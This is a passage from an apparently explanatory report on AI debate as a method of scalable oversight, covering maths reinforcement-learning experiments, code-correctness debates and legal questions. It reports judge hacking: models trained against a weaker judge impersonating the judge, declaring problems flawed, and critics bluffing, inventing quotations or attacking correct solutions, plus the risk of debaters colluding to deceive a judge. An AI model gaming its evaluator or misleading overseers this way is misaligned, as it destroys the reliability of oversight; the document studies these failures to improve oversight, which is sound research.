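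Mathematics also lets the model choose its own answer. In the training experiments on QuALITY, experimenters told each debater which answer to defend, so training could improve its arguments but not its answers. With mathematics problems, a proposer writes a solution and a critic attacks it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that they keep only the proposer's first response after training. The critic is there to make the reward more accurate, and they don't mind if it lies, as long as the proposer's solutions improve.

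### Training against a weaker judge

The paper behind that post, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, has the same title. They used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, and set half aside for testing. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout training.

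The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The larger model started slightly below that score but passed it after a little training, so a capability gap opened up during training.

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
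4. The proposer's reward is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes accept the solution, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model from its results in both roles.

RLAIF, in the title, stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The baseline used the same procedure without the critic, which amounts to training on the verdicts of open consultancy. As an upper reference, the researchers trained another copy with rewards based on the answer key.

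### Measuring whether the judge is being fooled

Judge accuracy is a poor warning sign here because it also depends on how many of the proposer's answers are correct. Kenton and colleagues instead tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with whether the answers are correct. The MCC is calculated from the number of correct answers that the judge accepts (TP) or rejects (FN) and the number of wrong answers that it accepts (FP) or rejects (TN).

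MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. In the earlier invented example of a model that is right 84% of the time, the judge was about 77% accurate with both open consultancy and open debate. But the MCC is 0 for consultancy, where the judge accepted right and wrong answers equally often, and about 0.33 for debate.

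Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of judge hacking. MCC falls if the proposer gets wrong answers accepted or the critic gets right answers rejected.

### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the MCC took much longer to fall and accuracy stayed near its peak. The table gives the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on the test problems.

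| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

gap recovered = (0.7474 − 0.7263) ÷ (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 ÷ 0.0467 ≈ 45%

The 45% is not comparable with the 62% for reading questions, because the weak baseline here is a model trained without a critic, while the baseline there was a judge answering alone. The 45% is also rough, because it is one small difference divided by another. The results come from three training runs without a critic, four with one and one with the answer key. The gap recovered would be 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 73.69%, or 66% if instead the answer-key run's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, 75.85%. These intervals are themselves too narrow, because they were calculated as if repeated attempts at the same problem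 were independent.

The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points, as Kenton and colleagues also argue. They needed the answer key to find each run's peak. A developer without a key wouldn't know when to stop, and training for too long without a critic made the model worse. Comparing peaks therefore probably understates how much a critic would help in practice. However, debate takes more training to reach its peak, partly because only about half of each batch teaches the model to write solutions.

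The model trained without a critic began to insert comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The model also used an authoritative tone or declared the problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A model trained with a critic still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't show the rest of this behaviour.

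Tricks like these carry over easily to new problems because they work on almost any problem, whereas a technique for counting lattice points helps only with some. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained on a fifth of the problems. The model that learned from the answer key did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The model that learned from the judge had less trouble winning the judge's approval on new problems. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore do a lot of damage.

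The team also tried to help the judge without an opponent. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because it often chose for reasons other than correctness. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak. These failures make it more likely that the improvement came from the critic itself and not just from extra structure.

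### When the critic fools the judge

In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge gave too much weight to length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. The researchers therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Training was stable at all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game.

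Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. A word limit is a crude restraint, since it may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. In theory, the critic only has to point out one bad step, and 150 words should usually be enough for that. But this judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a proof with a bad step can still end in the right answer. A judge that accepts the criticism may therefore still have to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

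The models' instructions mattered little by the end of training. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both critics pointed out skipped steps, quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and rarely conceded. In other runs, the prompt told the proposer to give wrong answers. It did so at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but training brought it to about the same peak accuracy as usual. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct than one that is following a prompt.

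To find out what held the critic back, the researchers trained critics with the answer key against a fixed proposer. A critic rewarded for reaching the right verdict itself learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay with the judge. In the logic puzzles of the 2024 comparison, the honest debater also often identified the flaw, but the judge failed to use it.

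### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This made hacking faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped further. With the reply, training with the weakened judge reached almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and only a critic. In preliminary tests, adding the reply didn't help with the normal judge, perhaps because that judge was already resisting hacking well.

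This is better evidence for a second round than the prompted experiments gave, where additional rounds made no significant difference. In debates before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer replied in capital letters. The judge still focused more on the mathematics after the reply. This may be because opposing bluffs partly cancel out, but the researchers say they don't fully understand why debate protects the judge.

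### Two experiments with less encouraging results

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a proposer and a critic against a weaker judge, in work that Kenton and colleagues discuss as a close parallel. The proposer became more accurate, and with the weaker of two judges it did better than a proposer trained without a critic. But the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, and the judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

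The proposer was able to keep improving while its judge got worse because reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem, so the judge only has to favour the right ones on average. If it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get more reward. But the proposer learns slowly from a judge that rejects nearly everything, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the difference in acceptance rates will last. The results also come from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline.

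*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould et al., 2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, used a cheaper approach that involved no training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 difficult questions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model read each critique and estimated how likely the solution was to be correct. Selecting the critiques that lower this estimate most imitates a critic trained to win, and selecting the solutions whose estimates stay highest after those critiques imitates a trained proposer. The method costs about $500 a question when a round of replies is added.

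The questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and only the proofs were mathematics. Adding an ordinary prompted critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing. On the proofs, letting the proposer reply to the critic lowered accuracy, and giving the proposer more room to think at the start worked better than debate.

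| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Similar to AIME | Competition problems from the MATH set | Code, visual puzzles, formal proofs |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among drafts |
| Main weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens per turn | One to three paragraphs |
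| Effect of a stronger critic | Protected the judge | Misled the judge | Little or none |

### Why the results differ

Kenton and Wells disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both found that debate can make a proposer more accurate and that a critic allowed to write enough will fool a weak judge. The word limit is probably the main reason the judge held up in one team's experiments but not in the other's.

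Problem difficulty may also have contributed. Kenton and colleagues note that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems, and think this is why that team cut the model's reasoning short. A critic is rewarded when solutions are rejected. When most solutions are right, there are few real errors to find, and bluffing earns more reward than careful checking. In the AIME-like set, the proposer initially got at least a third of the problems wrong, so an honest critic had many real errors to find.

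The judges differed too. Llama 3.1 8B is the model that tended to side with whichever argument it read first in Carro and colleagues' debates. When Wells and colleagues used a stronger judge, the hacking set in more slowly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal likewise found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

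The conflict with Arcadia Alignment's result is more puzzling. If a prompted critic works as well as an optimised one, as that result suggests, training the critic wastes money and creates a risk of judge hacking. But in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a critic that did not learn did no better than having no critic at all. One possible explanation is a difference in how much optimisation pressure the proposer was under. Over long training, a proposer can find a trick that works against the same critic on every problem. Picking the best of ten or twenty drafts is unlikely to turn up such a trick. Arcadia Alignment calls its result inconclusive and suggests that training the critic may start to matter only once the proposer has begun to exploit the fixed one.

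Its critics were also at a disadvantage because they could not reason privately before writing. They often listed several supposed flaws and retracted them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust them. A direct test would be to train two proposers at length on the same problems, one against a fixed critic and one against a critic that learns, and check whether only the first eventually loses accuracy.

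### What a correct answer leaves out

None of the competition-problem results show that the proposer's reasoning improved. A solution with two errors that cancel out gets full marks, and so does a lucky guess. This is also a problem for training on the answer key, but it is more serious for oversight, where people may want to rely on the argument. Formal proofs avoid it because a program checks every step. But where such a program exists, a developer can use it for the reward and has little need for a judge.

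The answer key may also be wrong, especially for hard problems. FrontierMath is a collection of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, once reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A revision in June, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%.

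Such errors would distort a debate experiment even if the answer key played no part in training. For example, a proposer who correctly called a problem flawed would appear to be hacking. Kenton and colleagues scored all their runs with the same key, so occasional errors should mostly cancel out in the comparison. But researchers who move to harder problems to keep up with better models will have less reason to trust small differences between runs. They would benefit from having experts re-examine cases where a strong debater and the key disagree.

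Most work that needs oversight has no answer key. Somebody can show which step of an incorrect integral is wrong, but flattering, poor advice may contain no such step. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on such tasks, and the main question they leave open is whether their result carries over. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose training with small models on these tasks and using a much stronger model in place of the answer key. That would reveal hacking that the stronger model can detect, but not tricks that fool both models. They also point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, so it offers no protection if the proposer and critic already cooperate to deceive the judge.

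## Does debate help a judge decide whether code is correct?

Debate can help with short programming problems if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong programs and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the largest study of this, only one of three pairs of models met both conditions on code. The result applies less to reviewing changes to real software, where a reviewer needs to know more than tests can show.

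### Three questions about code

Asking whether code is correct can mean several things, and each has a different answer key.

The simplest question is what a function returns for a particular input. An experimenter runs the function, and its output is the right answer, even if the programmer intended something else.

A harder question is whether a program solves a stated problem. The answer key is usually a set of hidden tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. Tests cover only some possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass them all. The tests can also be wrong.

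A code reviewer judges whether a change to an existing codebase does what the maintainers wanted, whether it opens a security hole, and whether other people will be able to maintain it. Tests can check only some of this. For the rest, experimenters can plant bugs and see who finds them, or ask experienced engineers, but neither method gives a full list of what is wrong with the change.

### Judges who cannot program

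A judge who has never programmed can see every line of a function and understand almost none of it, which creates a large capability gap even though nothing is hidden from them. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots at New York University with five such judges. Each judge saw a function, an input and two possible outputs, one of them a plausible wrong answer from GPT-4. Judges could question the models and search the web.

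| Pilot | Functions | Debaters | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | Harder | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

These numbers are far too small to show that consultancy works better. But it's a problem that consultancy worked so well, because a consultant defending a wrong answer should easily fool someone who can't read code. These models were very bad at lying. One function counted the sentences in "Hello world" that begin with "I", and the consultant defending the wrong answer, 1, resorted to a "metaphorical" reading of how sentences begin. In a debate about counting palindromes, the dishonest debater admitted that its own answer was implausible.

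Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function. It looks as though it converts 8 to base 3, which would give 22, so that wrong answer had a plausible explanation. But the function subtracts the base where a conversion would divide by it, so it returns 222.

Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the team removed those hints. On easy functions it still often refused or switched to the correct side. On harder ones it defended wrong answers more readily, but the honest debater also made more mistakes. The team tried giving the models a step-by-step record of the function running, altered for the dishonest side to fit the wrong answer, but this helped only slightly. The second pilot's consultancy score is also less impressive than it looks, because the reported averages imply that the consultant defended the wrong answer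 in only two of the ten sessions.

The group dropped the project for these reasons and did not count it as evidence against debate. That seems right, since the judges never faced a competent liar. A competent liar could invent Python rules that fit its answer, and the judge would have to look up the real ones. These judges searched only about twice per session, and several of those searches were only the name of a variable from the function. Anyone who repeats the experiment with a better liar will also need judges who know what to look up. One reader suggested that judges ask both debaters what to search for.

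### Programs that must pass hidden tests

Elasky and colleagues didn't tell any model to lie, which avoided the problem of bad liars. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes a solution, and another copy, the critic, decides for itself whether the solution is right. Both then argue for their views in two rounds of speeches. A weaker model reads the exchange and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

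They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

The last three columns of the table give the judge's macro-F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1. "Solution only" means the judge saw the solution but no arguments about it.

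| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
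| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings. In the same three, it also beat a judge who saw only the solution, by 15 to 19 points. In the other two pairings, debate and consultancy did not differ significantly, and the data rule out a gain from debate of more than about 3 to 5 points. These results are better evidence for debate with nothing hidden than the 2024 comparison was.

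However, the gain on code depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check of the program. When Elasky and colleagues removed this advice, the larger Qwen judge did much better in consultancy, which has no critic, and about the same in debate, so debate's lead shrank from 14 points to 7. They treat 7 as the safer estimate. When the 122B model was also the judge, the lead was 3 points with the original prompt and a statistically insignificant 2 points with the simpler one.

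Extra text or computing power probably doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers added a second consultant with its own solution, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smallest judge got worse.

### Why accuracy misleads

The 122B model solved 73.7% of the programming problems. A judge who accepted every program, like the judge in OpenTrust, would therefore be 73.7% accurate.

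Macro-F1 treats right and wrong programs as two groups and gives each group equal weight. For right programs, F1 is

F1 = 2 × right programs accepted ÷ (2 × right programs accepted + all mistaken verdicts)

The F1 for wrong programs uses the same formula, but with the number of wrong programs rejected in place of the number of right programs accepted. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The judge that accepts every program gets an F1 of 0.85 for right programs and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.42.

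The next table applies the error rates of the larger Qwen pair to 1,000 programs, of which 737 are right and 263 are wrong.

| Judge | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 737 | 263 | 73.7% | 0.42 |
| After consultancy | 702 | 160 | 80.5% | 0.70 |
| After debate | 703 | 87 | 87.9% | 0.83 |

The judge accepts about three in five incorrect programs after consultancy, but one in three after debate. It accepts as many correct programs after debate as after consultancy. Accuracy rises by only seven percentage points because most of the programs were correct.

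Macro-F1 has a weakness too. Even when a judge guesses at random, the score depends on how often it says "correct", so a critic might raise the score just by making the judge say "correct" less often. A researcher from earlier debate studies raised this problem in the comments on the post by Elasky and colleagues, who replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair. Judges who guessed at random but accepted programs as often as the real judges did would score 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with consultancy, which accounts for about one of the 14 points. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right programs accepted and the share of wrong programs rejected, which is 50% for any judge who guesses. It was also 14 points higher with debate, so debate did help these judges tell right programs from wrong ones.

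### When the critic helps

A model is usually better at checking a solution than at producing one. This was true of the debaters in all five pairings, so it can't explain why debate helped in only three. Elasky and colleagues propose a two-part condition.

- The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the three successful pairings, the paper's error counts put the critic's macro-F1 roughly 12 to 20 points above that of a judge who saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse.
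- The judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Claude Opus reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and noted whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the successful pairings, judges did so in at least 91% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the consultancies but only 31% of the debates.

One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program treated a total as impossible only if it was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge went through the examples in the problem statement, ticked them off in a table and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge learned the correct minimum, worked it out for itself and tried the case of three nodes with a total of 3. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, so the program was wrong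 to treat 3 as possible.

The critic did much the same in a puzzle where the proposer claimed that the answer was made of four copies of the input, some flipped. Without a critic, the judge confirmed only cells that the consultant had already checked and never tried the rule on the third example, which would have disproved it.

A good objection doesn't help a judge who doesn't check it. In another programming problem, the critic pointed out that the program failed when n was zero. The program had no special case for zero, but the gpt-oss judge replied that it did and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

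The two-part condition is plausible, but five pairings are not enough to establish it. Elasky and colleagues derived it from the same results it explains. In every pairing, either both parts held or both failed, so we can't tell whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models, so the condition may partly be another way of saying that those models were more capable.

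The gpt-oss pair gained nothing from debate on code, but on mathematics problems that the team added in June 2026, it was 5 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. However, its judge did about as well when it saw only the solution (a macro-F1 of 0.750, compared with 0.746 after a debate). Debate beat consultancy here because consultancy made the judge worse than it was with the solution alone.

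Replies between the debaters made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in at least 94% of cases. For labelling solutions from models that aren't being trained, one critique seems to be enough, and it takes less compute than a full debate.

### Does the judge add anything?

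A judge who copied the critic's opinion would have done about as well as the real judges. On code, the 122B critic misjudged 10.7% of the programs, while the judge who read the debate misjudged 12.1%. On the puzzles, the judges beat their critics by only one to three points.

The judges also did much worse when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong on hard problems, which explains some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judges' behavior is "rubber stamping". This is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking, unless judges often check only superficially and then agree with the critic. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may share blind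 spots.

Relying on the critic did little harm here because the critic could agree with the proposer and gained nothing by winning, so it had no reason to mislead anyone. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also objected that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" (a model that marks answers with some extra help) and that oversight needs tests with real opponents. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial and plan to train debaters with both cooperative and competitive rewards. In the mathematics experiments, critics trained to win learned to attack correct solutions, and a judge that copies its critic would offer little protection against that.

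### When the tests are wrong

Three months before their positive result, two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, published a mostly negative one. *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (February 2026) found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In one format, two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program, and the judge, the smaller GPT-5-nano, could accept both, one or neither. When both programs failed their tests, the judge's verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako attribute this gap to the judge assuming that at least one of two confident debaters must be right.

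In their later paper, Elasky and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests. One task was to produce a series of values covering a range of dates, including both end dates. January 1 to January 10 should give ten values, but the correct answer according to the test was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, the judge accepted them, and this was scored as a mistake by the judge. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 Python problems. The researchers' review found faults in 646 of them, most often a description that allowed more than one reading. Language models did most of the reviewing, so the count is approximate, but the review also found nine of ten bugs users had already reported.

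Bad tests can't be the only explanation, though, because in the same experiments debate mostly failed to help on logic puzzles, which have exact answers. The models were also weaker than the ones in the successful pairings.

Tests taken from real software have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems in which a model must fix a reported bug in an open-source Python project. Hidden tests decide whether the model succeeded. Some of these tests check that the bug is fixed, and the others check that the rest of the software still works. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

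Some tests were too narrow. One imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix fails unless it uses that name. Other tests were too broad. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests check the fixes for three bugs. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models often failed them, so the other problems are probably in better shape. Even so, the 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set.

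The audit also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems and solutions. A judge model might therefore have memorized the official fix, and a debater might produce it without being able to explain why it works.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

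A debate experiment with such an answer key can count correct judgments as mistakes. Suppose 70 of 100 programs are right, but overly strict tests fail 10 of these. A perfect judge would score 90% and would appear to wrongly accept a quarter of the 40 programs that failed the tests. Tests that check too little pass programs with bugs, so a critic who finds a real bug appears to have invented it. The engineers considered such weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the AI-assisted review found 4.1%. Experimenters who let models clean up their tests may therefore miss many of the faults that make a good critic look wrong.

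### Critics for human reviewers

Work on AI critics for code began before these debate experiments. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family to criticise code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They planted bugs in the code so that they knew which errors the critic should find.

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to a program and describes it.
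2. The contractor checks that an existing AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares several critiques of the program, knowing where the bug is.
4. Training makes the critic more likely to write the kind of critique that contractors prefer.

The trained critic found many more planted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, and did so more often when it wrote longer critiques. People who edited the critic's draft caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

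Planting a bug makes it easy to check whether a critic finds it, but the program may have other bugs that nobody has recorded. The contractors who rated the critiques also had a description of a known bug. A reviewer at work has no such description and, much like the judge in a debate, has to decide which of the critic's complaints are real. The results from people who edited the critic's draft are therefore more relevant to oversight than the critic's own score. These results suggest that experienced programmers can filter out some false complaints, but they don't show how well someone who can't read the code would do.

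### From contest problems to code review

The judges in the contest experiments had to work out what a program would do by reading it, and several failures came from misreading the code. The gpt-oss judge made up a special case for zero. In another debate, a critic reported a bug in a correct program because it skipped a line while tracing it. In a third, the Qwen judge overruled both debaters over a supposed bug that the preceding line prevented. A human reviewer could have run each program, so in that respect the experiments make judging harder than it needs to be.

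However, a reviewer can't learn what the code ought to do by running it. A contest problem comes with a full statement of what counts as correct, but in a real project, the reviewer may need to know whether an empty file should cause an error or produce an empty report, and perhaps nobody has written that down. Two debaters can argue for either choice indefinitely. It would be more useful for one of them to notice that the maintainers need to decide.

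Security holes are closer to contest bugs, because one example can prove that a hole exists. McAleese and colleagues describe a program that should open only files in a folder called "/safedir", which it enforces by checking whether the file's path begins with those characters. A file in "/safedir_old" would pass, even though it's outside the folder. Anyone can confirm this without knowing much about security. But a critic's failure to find a hole is only weak evidence that the program is safe, and it's weaker still if its author may have hidden one on purpose.

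A debater can't show that code is hard to maintain by giving an input that makes it fail, because the problem is that its structure will confuse the next person who has to change it. To measure maintainability, experimenters could ask several engineers to rate the code, or wait to see which changes the project later had to rewrite, but projects also rewrite code for many other reasons.

The size of the code is also a problem. A contest program usually fits on a page or two, while a change to a large codebase can break something in a file that the reviewer never opens. There would then be an information gap between the critic and the reviewer as well as a capability gap, and the critic could help by quoting the relevant file, as debaters do with stories. The contest experiments don't test this. Elasky and colleagues plan to study the long records that coding agents produce, in which a critic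 might point a judge to an undocumented edit or an attempt to cover something up.

The results so far support using critics on code when someone can state the correct behavior and run the critic's counterexample. A fair test of debate in code review could use changes that a project accepted and later had to fix. The later fix would be evidence of what the reviewers missed. The changes would have to be newer than the models' training data, and engineers would still need to check any other bugs the critics reported.

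## Can debate establish the right answer to a legal question?

In principle, debate can establish the right answer when a legal question depends on a clause or fact that the judge can check. When the law allows two readings, debate can show the judge how they differ, but there may be no right answer. This is mostly a prediction, because there seems to be no published test of whether debate helps a weaker judge decide legal questions with known answers.

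### Four kinds of legal question

Calculating someone's income tax means applying fixed rules to stated facts, much like working out what a function returns. The best-known test of this is the Statutory Reasoning Assessment, or SARA. According to *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), it contains nine sections of US tax law and 376 short invented cases, of which 100 ask how much tax a person owes and 276 ask whether a statement follows from the law and the facts. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) translates the law and the cases into Prolog, a programming language for logic, so a program can compute every answer. But *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) points out that the sections had first been edited to make them self-contained and unambiguous. The editing removed what lawyers would argue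 about, which is partly why the answer key is reliable.

Lawyers also ask what an earlier case held, meaning the point of law that the court decided and that later courts should follow. Labels that people have checked could serve as the answer key. *LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) used language models to sort about 2.9 million sentences from US court opinions into six roles, such as fact, issue and analysis. Human checks of the labels reached an agreement score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. However, a single label covers rules, laws and holdings, including references to them, so a sentence that cites an older case gets the same label as one that states the court's own holding. Even a perfect label wouldn't settle which other situations a holding covers, for example whether a ruling about a dog bite also applies to a parrot bite.

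A client may care most about how a court will rule. The eventual ruling is a convenient answer key, but it may be wrong, a higher court may overturn it, and it may depend on who heard the case. *The Judge Variable* (2025) investigates the last possibility by training some models on the decisions of individual judges and another on the decisions of many.

Even rulings don't always fit a yes-or-no answer key. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) includes 242 US immigration appeals, half labelled accepted and half dismissed. It counts a case as accepted if the appeals office sent it back for another look, typically because evidence was missing or the first office made a procedural error. The applicant in such a case may still lose. The facts in each question also come from the appeals office's written decision, so they are the facts the office thought worth mentioning after it had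 decided the case.

Disputed provisions are the hardest case. There may be no right answer until a court chooses a reading, which then binds the courts below it. Experimenters could ask lawyers to grade the arguments instead. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people score models' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The three people agreed on which of three setups was best, but their agreement on how comprehensive an answer was reached only 0.09, where 1 is perfect. Three model judges agreed with one another more (0.41), but their scores tracked the average human score only weakly. An answer key built from such grades could rank whole methods, but it would be too noisy to mark single verdicts.

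### A tax question in debate

Suppose Carla is married but lives apart from her husband, Dan, and wants to know whether she counts as unmarried for this year's taxes. Under a simplified version of the US rule, she does if she meets three conditions:

- She files her own tax return.
- She pays more than half the cost of the home where her child lives.
- Her husband was not a member of the household during the last six months of the year.

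Alice argues that Carla counts as unmarried, and Bob argues that she doesn't. The judge has never studied law.

Alice lists the conditions and says that Carla meets all of them, because she filed alone, she paid all the rent, and Dan moved out in the summer. Bob accepts the first two points and disputes the third. He quotes the words "during the last six months" and produces a letter in which Dan says he left on July 20. The judge sides with Bob because the last six months of the year begin on July 1, before Dan left.

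The judge didn't need to know any tax law, but did need to know that no exception had been left out. It is the opponent's job to point out any that were. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Japan's Civil Code, which lets an adult under guardianship cancel contracts, except for purchases of daily necessities and the like. A debater who quoted only the first half of that article would seem to have won until the opponent quoted the rest.

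In a second version of the case, Dan moved out in May, but in October he slept in Carla's spare room three nights a week while he looked for a flat. Alice says a household is a group of people who share meals and money, and Dan shared neither. Bob says a household is whoever lives under the same roof, and that the rule exists to help parents who run a home alone. Both quote the rule correctly, and they agree about where Dan slept.

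The debate has again narrowed a question about Carla's taxes to a few words. If a regulation or an earlier case defines "member of the household", one debater can cite it and the judge can look it up. Otherwise the judge has to choose between the rule's wording and its purpose. In five experiments, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that some language models weigh a rule's text and purpose much as people do when deciding whether somebody broke it. A model could therefore make this choice much as a layperson would, but a tax court might decide differently.

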